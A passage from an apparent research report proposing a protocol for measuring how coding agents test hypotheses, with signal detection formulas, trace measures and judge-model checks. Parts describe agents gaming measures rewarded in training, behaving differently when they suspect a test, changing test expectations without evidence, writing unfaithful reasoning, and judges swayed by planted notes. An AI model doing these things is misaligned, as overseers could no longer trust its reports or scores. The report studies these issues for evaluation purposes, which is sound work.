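Settings can also change how an agent behaves. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to very high, it inspected its own changes after the last edit in 66.8% of runs, up from 12.7%. Researchers who pool different agents or settings could easily mistake such a habit for a cause of success.

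The reasoning graphs have the same problem, as the rates for each model show.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent evidence | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and most often revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence, but it also had the highest rate of ignored evidence. It made the most tool calls, so it had more results to leave unmentioned. The exact rates are uncertain because the text accompanying the table gives revision rates after refutation of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. These figures compare three models and don't show whether a model's successful runs contained more revisions than its failed ones.

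Models also differ in how many hypotheses they propose. Under Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol, GPT-5.5 averaged 14.7 hypotheses per run, compared with 6.7 for GPT-5.4 mini and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. More hypotheses are not in themselves a sign of success, as Vessey's novices showed.

There is less evidence from within a single model. Besides search loops, the best candidates in Shu and colleagues' data come from comparing runs of the same model in two harnesses. The table shows how often a run differed noticeably from a reference run on the same task.

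| Where the runs differed | Opus 4.6, failed runs | Opus 4.6, runs in general | GPT-5.4, failed runs | GPT-5.4, runs in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | 38.5% | 18.6% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Stability of edits | 15.4% | 13.2% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| How the run ended | 38.5% | 13.6% | 57.4% | 47.0% |

For Opus 4.6, an unusual choice of files or an unusual ending, such as an unresolved dead end, was a warning sign of failure. For GPT-5.4, the choice of files was almost no help in identifying failures, because the model chose different files in the two harnesses whether or not it failed. The comparisons of failed runs cover only 52 tasks for Opus and 101 for GPT-5.4.

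In FixedBench, the link between checking the Git history and correctly leaving the code alone also comes from a comparison within one model, Sonnet 4.6. Checking the history bears directly on whether the bug still exists, but differences between tasks may explain the link.

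## A protocol for measuring hypothesis testing in coding agents

Each study so far measures one part of the problem. Measuring agents' decisions, experiments and reasoning on the same tasks would show whether agents that test their hypotheses also make fewer fixes that are unneeded or address the wrong cause.

The protocol below is this report's proposal, and nobody has run it as a whole. It uses standard statistics and adapts several measures from published work. The five task versions, the use of rival programs and the counting rules are this report's own unless the text names a source.

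### Five versions of one task

Researchers start with a real bug that developers have already diagnosed and fixed, and build five versions of the task from it.

| Version | State of the code | Bug report | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug present | The original faulty code | Describes the symptom only | Fix the program |
| Bug fixed | The developers' fix is in place | The same | Leave the program alone and say why |
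| Partly fixed | The reported example works, but related cases still fail | The same | Complete the fix |
| Faulty test | The developers' fix is in place, but a visible test expects the wrong result | The same | Leave the program alone, and correct or report the test |
| Wrong diagnosis | The original faulty code | Adds a confident but false cause | Fix the true cause |

Every bug would appear in all five versions, so no version would have easier bugs than another. In FixedBench, by contrast, the partial tasks were harder than the other tasks. Researchers would write a partial fix for each bug themselves.

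The hidden tests must distinguish between the versions. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair software while using its graphical interface, includes a task only if its tests fail on the faulty program, pass on a reference repair and reject plausible partial repairs. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the date, but typing an invalid date should keep the old one, so the tests must reject a repair that removes the date in both cases. The same rule would confirm that a partly fixed version is still broken.

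An agent could also identify the version from the Git history without examining the code. To prevent this, the latest commit should be similar in size in every version, and the partial fix should have the same commit message as the full one.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of four questions to catch models that ignore the situation. One set pairs a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Each device helps in one room and does harm in the other, so knowing only the device or only the room isn't enough. Researchers could build similar sets from two bugs, A and B, in one project. One copy of the code would have only A fixed and the other only B, and the agent would receive each copy with a report of A and with a report of B. It should edit the program only in the two combinations where the reported bug is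 still present. An agent that reacts only to the wording of the report would get half of the four wrong.

A coding agent can submit an empty patch because it decided to leave the code alone, ran out of time, or gave up on a hard bug. A failed action can also look like a decision not to act. Three models in Liu et al. tried to transfer $5 million from a bank account and failed only because the account held less than $5,000. The protocol therefore records whether the agent edited the program, said that no edit was needed, or stopped without deciding.

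### Separating judgement from readiness to edit

An agent may edit working code because it can't tell that the code works, or because it edits whenever it is at all uncertain. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two causes. On a test of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time.

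Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates an agent's sensitivity from its reluctance to edit. Let *H* be the share of broken versions in which the agent edits the program, and *F* the share of working versions in which it does. The theory uses these rates to calculate sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well the agent tells broken versions from working ones, and the criterion, *c*, which measures how reluctant it is to edit.

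*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that the agent gathers evidence that the code is broken, and edits if the amount of evidence passes a threshold. *d′* is the distance between the average amount when the code is broken and the average amount when it works, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

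An agent that edits 84% of broken versions and 16% of working ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. An agent that edits 50% and 2.3% also has a *d′* of 2, but its *c* is 1. It tells broken code from working code equally well but needs more evidence before it edits. An edit rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction, which adds half an edit to each count and one run to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) also uses this correction.

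Researchers should calculate *d′* separately for each pair of versions, because an agent may easily tell an untouched bug from a fixed one but be unable to tell a partial fix from a complete one.

### The calculation on FixedBench's figures

The next table applies the formulas to the edit rates that Gloaguen and colleagues published. *H* comes from the partial task and *F* from the resolved task. The 95% margins are approximate and treat all runs as independent.

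| Model and prompt | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.16 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.14 |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 18.7% | 19.5% | −0.03 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 22.7% | 39.5% | −0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 6.4% | 11.5% | −0.32 ± 0.41 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |

The abstain-or-fix prompt made Sonnet 4.6 clearly more reluctant to edit, raising *c* by 0.41 ± 0.21. Its *d′* rose by 0.13 ± 0.41, which is no evidence that it got better at telling inadequate fixes from complete ones. The true change in *d′* could be anything from a small decline to a moderate improvement.

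The two rates come from different sets of tasks, and this mismatch can distort *d′*. An agent that gives up on a hard partial task submits an empty patch, which lowers *H* and therefore *d′*. GPT-5.4 mini's *d′* with the plain issue is below zero by more than its margin, and the mismatch is a more likely explanation than a preference for editing working code.

The untouched bugs are a fairer comparison because they use the same 200 tasks as the resolved version. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 72.0% of them with the plain issue and 72.5% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. These rates are lower limits for *H*, so *d′* was at least 0.97 and 1.46 respectively. The limits don't show whether the prompt improved the agent's judgement. The edit rate on untouched bugs would, but the published table doesn't give it.

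### Prompts and the criterion

Prompts mostly change the criterion in other settings too. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt and measured refusals. After adjusting for model and prompt clarity, prompt type accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion, *c*, and 8% in sensitivity, *d′*.

Liu and colleagues found more mixed results with AgentAbstain's paired tasks. A detailed instruction to check each request before acting barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's *d′*, from 1.73 to 1.77, but made the model so cautious that it got fewer pairs right. The same instruction raised *d′* from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The people who wrote the instruction knew which kinds of problem the benchmark contained, so its wording may have hinted at what to look for. A prompt that names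 particular checks could therefore improve a coding agent's judgement as well as make it more cautious.

Training can also change only the criterion. Dong and colleagues trained four models to act more readily and found no significant change in sensitivity. A developer could instead train an agent to act less readily and report fewer unneeded fixes, even though the agent is no better at recognising working code.

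Values of *c* also can't be compared across benchmarks because, as Dong and colleagues point out, *c* depends on the mix of examples in each. It can also depend on what the prompt implies about that mix. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how models judge whether a text was written by AI. When the stated share of AI texts was raised from 20% to 80%, *c* moved by 1.19 on average and *d′* by 0.14. The prompt should therefore not mention how many reports are stale, and researchers shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small changes in *d′*.

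### What to count in a trace

Edit rates show whether an agent made the right decision, and the trace can show how it got there. The protocol uses six measures.

| Measure | Count | Out of | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction before the first edit | Runs in which the agent tries the reported case on the unmodified program | All runs | Cases that can't run in the environment |
| Discriminating tests | Commands whose result differs between the agent's hypothesis and at least one rival | Commands that run the program, from the first hypothesis to the first edit | File reads, searches and installations |
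| Revision after refutation | Hypotheses that the agent drops or changes before its next edit | Hypotheses that a result has contradicted | Results that fit both the hypothesis and its rivals |
| Check on the starting code | Failures for which the agent first runs the same test on the code it started with | Failing tests that the agent dismisses as old or unrelated | Tests that can't run on that code |
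| Removal of the fix | Runs in which the agent takes its fix out, checks whether the failure returns, and restores the fix if it is needed | Runs with a code change and a working reproduction | Failures that come and go at random |
| Unsupported change to a test | Changes that the agent makes without consulting independent evidence of the intended behaviour | All expectations in existing tests that the agent changes, weakens or deletes | Renaming and formatting |

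A high score is good on the first five measures and bad on the last.

The protocol follows Gloaguen and colleagues in giving an agent credit for trying to reproduce the bug if it tries the reported case before changing the program. The agent may edit tests or helper scripts first, and it still gets credit if it undoes any edits to the program before trying the case. By their judge model's count, Sonnet 4.6 met this standard in 42.5% of runs with the plain issue, 70.0% when told to reproduce the bug and 81.5% with the abstain-or-fix prompt. Agents don't always follow such instructions, so researchers need to check what the agent did instead of relying on the prompt.

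Discriminating tests are the hardest to count in real code. Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault in their gene networks. For software, researchers could instead write a few programs, each with a different fault that produces the reported symptom. They would then run the agent's commands on each program to see which commands give different results. They would have to exclude commands that only display source code, since the files differ by design. Reading code is still a good way to find a fault, so the protocol records it separately.

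The rate should be compared with a chance level, as in the gene-network study. Researchers could pool the commands that many agents ran on the same task and draw as many at random as the agent ran. If 20% of the pool discriminates between the rivals, an agent that scores 22% has chosen its tests little better than chance. The result depends on which rivals the researchers thought of, so they should publish the programs and fix the list before running any agents.

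An agent could score perfectly on revision by abandoning its hypothesis after every result. Gogleva and colleagues also gave models results that didn't distinguish between two causes, and the models wrongly switched hypothesis in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. The protocol therefore reports both how often agents revise after refutations and how often they revise after uninformative results.

Removing the fix, like running a test with and without the patch, can expose unneeded fixes, although something else, such as a newly installed package, may also have cured the failure. It can't expose most fixes that address the wrong cause. For example, Zeller's shortened loop would pass this check because restoring the original loop brings the failure back.

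The timing of evidence matters too. Liu and colleagues examined tasks where the reason to hold back appeared only while the agent was working, and located the first result that revealed it. Agents held back in 62.6% of these runs. They saw the evidence and went ahead anyway in 27.6%, never found it in 8.6%, and acted before seeing it in 1.2%. Sorting unneeded fixes the same way would show whether agents need to get better at finding evidence or at acting on it.

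### Scoring an invented run

Suppose a shop's monthly report leaves out orders placed late on the last day of the month. The true cause is an end date set to midnight at the start of that day. The rival programs contain a time-zone error that moves late orders into the next month and an export that drops the last row. An agent works as follows:

1. It runs the March report with one order from the evening of 31 March, and the order is missing.
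2. It writes that a time-zone conversion has probably moved the order into April.
3. It replaces the order with another from the same evening, and that one is missing too.
4. It runs the April report. The order isn't there.
5. It drops the time-zone idea, reads the database query and blames the end date.
6. It corrects the end date, and the order appears in the March report.
7. It runs the project's tests, and two fail. One concerns the layout of a PDF, and the other expects 40 orders in March but now gets 41.
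8. It writes that the PDF failure is an old problem.
9. It changes the expected number from 40 to 41 without looking at the test data, and submits.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction before the first edit | 1 of 1 | Step 1 |
| Discriminating tests | 1 of 2 | All three explanations predict the result of step 3, but only the time-zone error puts the order in April |
| Revision after refutation | 1 of 1 | Step 5 |
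| Check on the starting code | 0 of 1 | The agent never ran the PDF test on the original code |
| Removal of the fix | 0 of 1 | The agent didn't try it |
| Unsupported change to a test | 1 of 1 | The agent took the new number from the program's output |

The diagnosis and the patch are right, and the new expectation of 41 may be too. This agent tested its diagnosis well but checked its finished work badly. Adding the six scores together would hide the difference between it and an agent with the opposite habits, so the scores should be kept separate from each other and from the verdicts on the diagnosis and the patch.

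Step 2 is easy to score if the agent wrote down its hypothesis. If it didn't, researchers could copy the session just before the first edit and ask the copy what it thinks the cause is, leaving the original run undisturbed. The copy might make up a hypothesis when asked, so it would be sensible to ask several copies and see whether they agree.

### Checking the judges

A script can detect most reproductions, checks on the starting code, removals of the fix and edits to tests, because they leave commands and file changes behind. A person or a judge model has to identify hypotheses and revisions.

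A judge model's errors can shift a rate up or down. Let *t* be the true share of runs with some behaviour, *r* the judge's recall (the share of real cases that it labels) and *s* its specificity (the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unlabelled). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share that the judge will report, *p*, as

*p* = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*)

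*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves this for the true share:

*t* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

FixedBench's judge had a recall of 75.0%. Gloaguen and colleagues don't publish its specificity, but if we assume it was 88%, a reported rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 60%, and a reported rate of 20% to a true rate of about 13%. They checked the judge on runs with the edit prompt, but their main comparison uses runs with the plain issue, where the judge's error rates may differ.

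The correction works only if researchers know the judge's error rates precisely. If 20 of 50 hand-labelled traces contain a behaviour and the judge finds 15 of them, its recall is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Each agent also needs its own hand-labelled sample, because the judge's accuracy may vary with the model's style.

Wang and colleagues used a stronger procedure in FeatureArc. Before seeing any hidden test results, three judge models labelled what the agent did, and the majority decided each label. One of the researchers then labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels. The researcher's labels matched the models' in 89% to 97% of cases on most questions, and in 41 of 44 cases on whether the agent had evidence for dismissing a failure. A second person labelling the same sample would show how much of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions.

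Judge models can also have confirmation bias. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models full traces and tools for checking the agent's work. They then falsely told the judges, in one added sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judges had otherwise got right. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run overturned about 10%.

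The two Claude judges usually investigated properly, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Their verdicts flipped more often when they had investigated longer, so telling a judge to investigate more may not help. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts reduced harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a correct note fixed a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

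An agent's trace is full of statements that could influence a judge, such as "I have confirmed the root cause". Brown and colleagues found that a false note had about half its usual effect on judges when it was placed among the agent's own messages, which is still a large effect. The judge should therefore label the commands and outputs first, without seeing the agent's final summary, the version of the task or the test results. It should also receive neutral questions, because asking judges to check for an error influenced them much less than asserting that there was one.

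### When stated reasoning is hidden or unfaithful

Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, and even the full text may not describe what determined the model's actions. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which models had already settled on a conclusion and then wrote reasoning to justify it. An agent could write "this rules out the cache" after a test and then edit the cache anyway, or choose the right file for a reason it never mentions.

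The protocol therefore gives credit for actions. A hypothesis counts as tested only if the agent ran something that could have contradicted it, and as revised only if later commands or edits are consistent with the change. Researchers should calculate each measure with and without the reasoning text, and treat a large gap between the two results as a warning.

A stronger check is to change a result and restart the agent. In the invented run, we could make the order appear in the April report at step 4. If the agent still blames the end date, that result probably had little influence on its diagnosis. This check requires many extra runs, so it suits a sample of traces better than the whole set.

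### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects an evaluation may be more careful than in ordinary work, or may guess what the researchers want. FixedBench didn't measure this effect. A report of a bug that the latest commit fixes looks artificial, and a model that has read about FixedBench may recognise the trick. High abstention rates would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in real projects.

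Researchers can reduce the risk by using recent bugs from less familiar projects, mixing all five versions with ordinary tasks, and leaving some harmless commits between the fix and the current code. They can also search the traces for remarks about tests or benchmarks and compare those runs with the others. This comparison is only suggestive, because an agent can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, and the tasks that raise more suspicion may differ in other ways.

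A more direct experiment would change only the cues that the task is a test. Half the runs would use a realistic project with a normal name and history, and the other half would use the same code in a folder called "benchmark". If *c* differs between the two halves, the agent's readiness to edit depends on whether the task looks like a test, and its score probably won't carry over to ordinary work.

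### Measures that become targets

If developers reward agents for scoring well on these measures in training, agents may learn to produce steps that only look right. An agent could run a trivial script before its first edit to get credit for a reproduction, or list a weak rival hypothesis just to refute it. It could also avoid stating hypotheses, which would remove its failures from the denominator of the revision rate.

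Several of the counting rules make it harder for an agent to raise its scores without properly testing its hypotheses. A reproduction has to run the reported case, and a discriminating test has to give different results on rival programs that the agent never sees. Researchers should also report the size of each denominator, so that a fall in the number of stated hypotheses is visible. Developers who use the measures in training should keep a separate set of tasks and rival programs for evaluation. If the scores rise while the rate of unneeded and wrong-cause fixes stays the same, the agent has probably learned to perform the steps without benefiting from them.

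### Obvious bugs

Zeller doesn't expect a full investigation of every simple bug, and the protocol shouldn't require one. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in an error message shouldn't lose credit for skipping experiments. Even in the gene-network study, 14 of the 60 networks had only one fault that fitted the starting symptoms, so there was no other fault to rule out.

Before any agent runs, two developers should read each bug report and the relevant code, then mark the task as ambiguous if they can think of a second plausible cause and obvious if they can't. Discriminating tests and revision apply only to the ambiguous tasks. Reproduction applies more widely, but an agent can also learn from the Git history that a bug is gone. In the fixed version, finding the right commit and reading the change should count as an alternative to reproduction, and researchers would report it in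 a separate column.

### How many tasks and runs

With one run on each of 200 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The table also shows them for 40 cases because several measures apply to only some of the runs.

| Measured rate | 95% margin, 200 cases | 95% margin, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.9 points | ±15.5 points |
| 35% | ±6.6 | ±14.8 |
| 20% | ±5.5 | ±12.4 |
| 10% | ±4.2 | ±9.3 |

In FeatureArc, agents dismissed a failing test in about one in eight stages. At that rate, 200 runs would yield only 25 cases for the check on the starting code, and a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. With 200 broken and 200 working versions, edit rates of 70% and 30% respectively would give a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.05 ± 0.26.

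The same agent also behaves differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With an unchanged setup, the gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always choose their most likely output didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

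Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each on all 500 tasks, given the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. With 200 tasks the random variation is larger, so by the same method a 2-point difference takes about 22 runs of each agent and a 5-point difference about four. These estimates assume that edit rates vary from run to run about as much as success rates do.

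For the same total number of runs, adding tasks reduces the margin of error more than repeating runs on the same tasks. Suppose an agent edits in 35% of cases, and half of the variation comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs of the same task. One run on each of 200 tasks would give a margin of 6.6 points. Five runs on each of those tasks would reduce it to 5.1, while one run on each of 1,000 tasks would reduce it to 3.0. Researchers who want an average rate for bugs in general should therefore add tasks first.

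Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of the game tasks in CUA-SWE on the first attempt and 34.5% in all three, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.3% and 3.4%. An agent that leaves an already fixed program alone in three runs out of five hasn't reliably recognised that the bug is gone, but a single run could make it look as if it had.

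Running five versions of 200 tasks five times each takes 5,000 runs for each combination of agent and prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000, so the experiment is feasible for a well-funded group. A smaller group could start with the fixed, partly fixed and untouched versions, which are enough to calculate *d′* on matched tasks.
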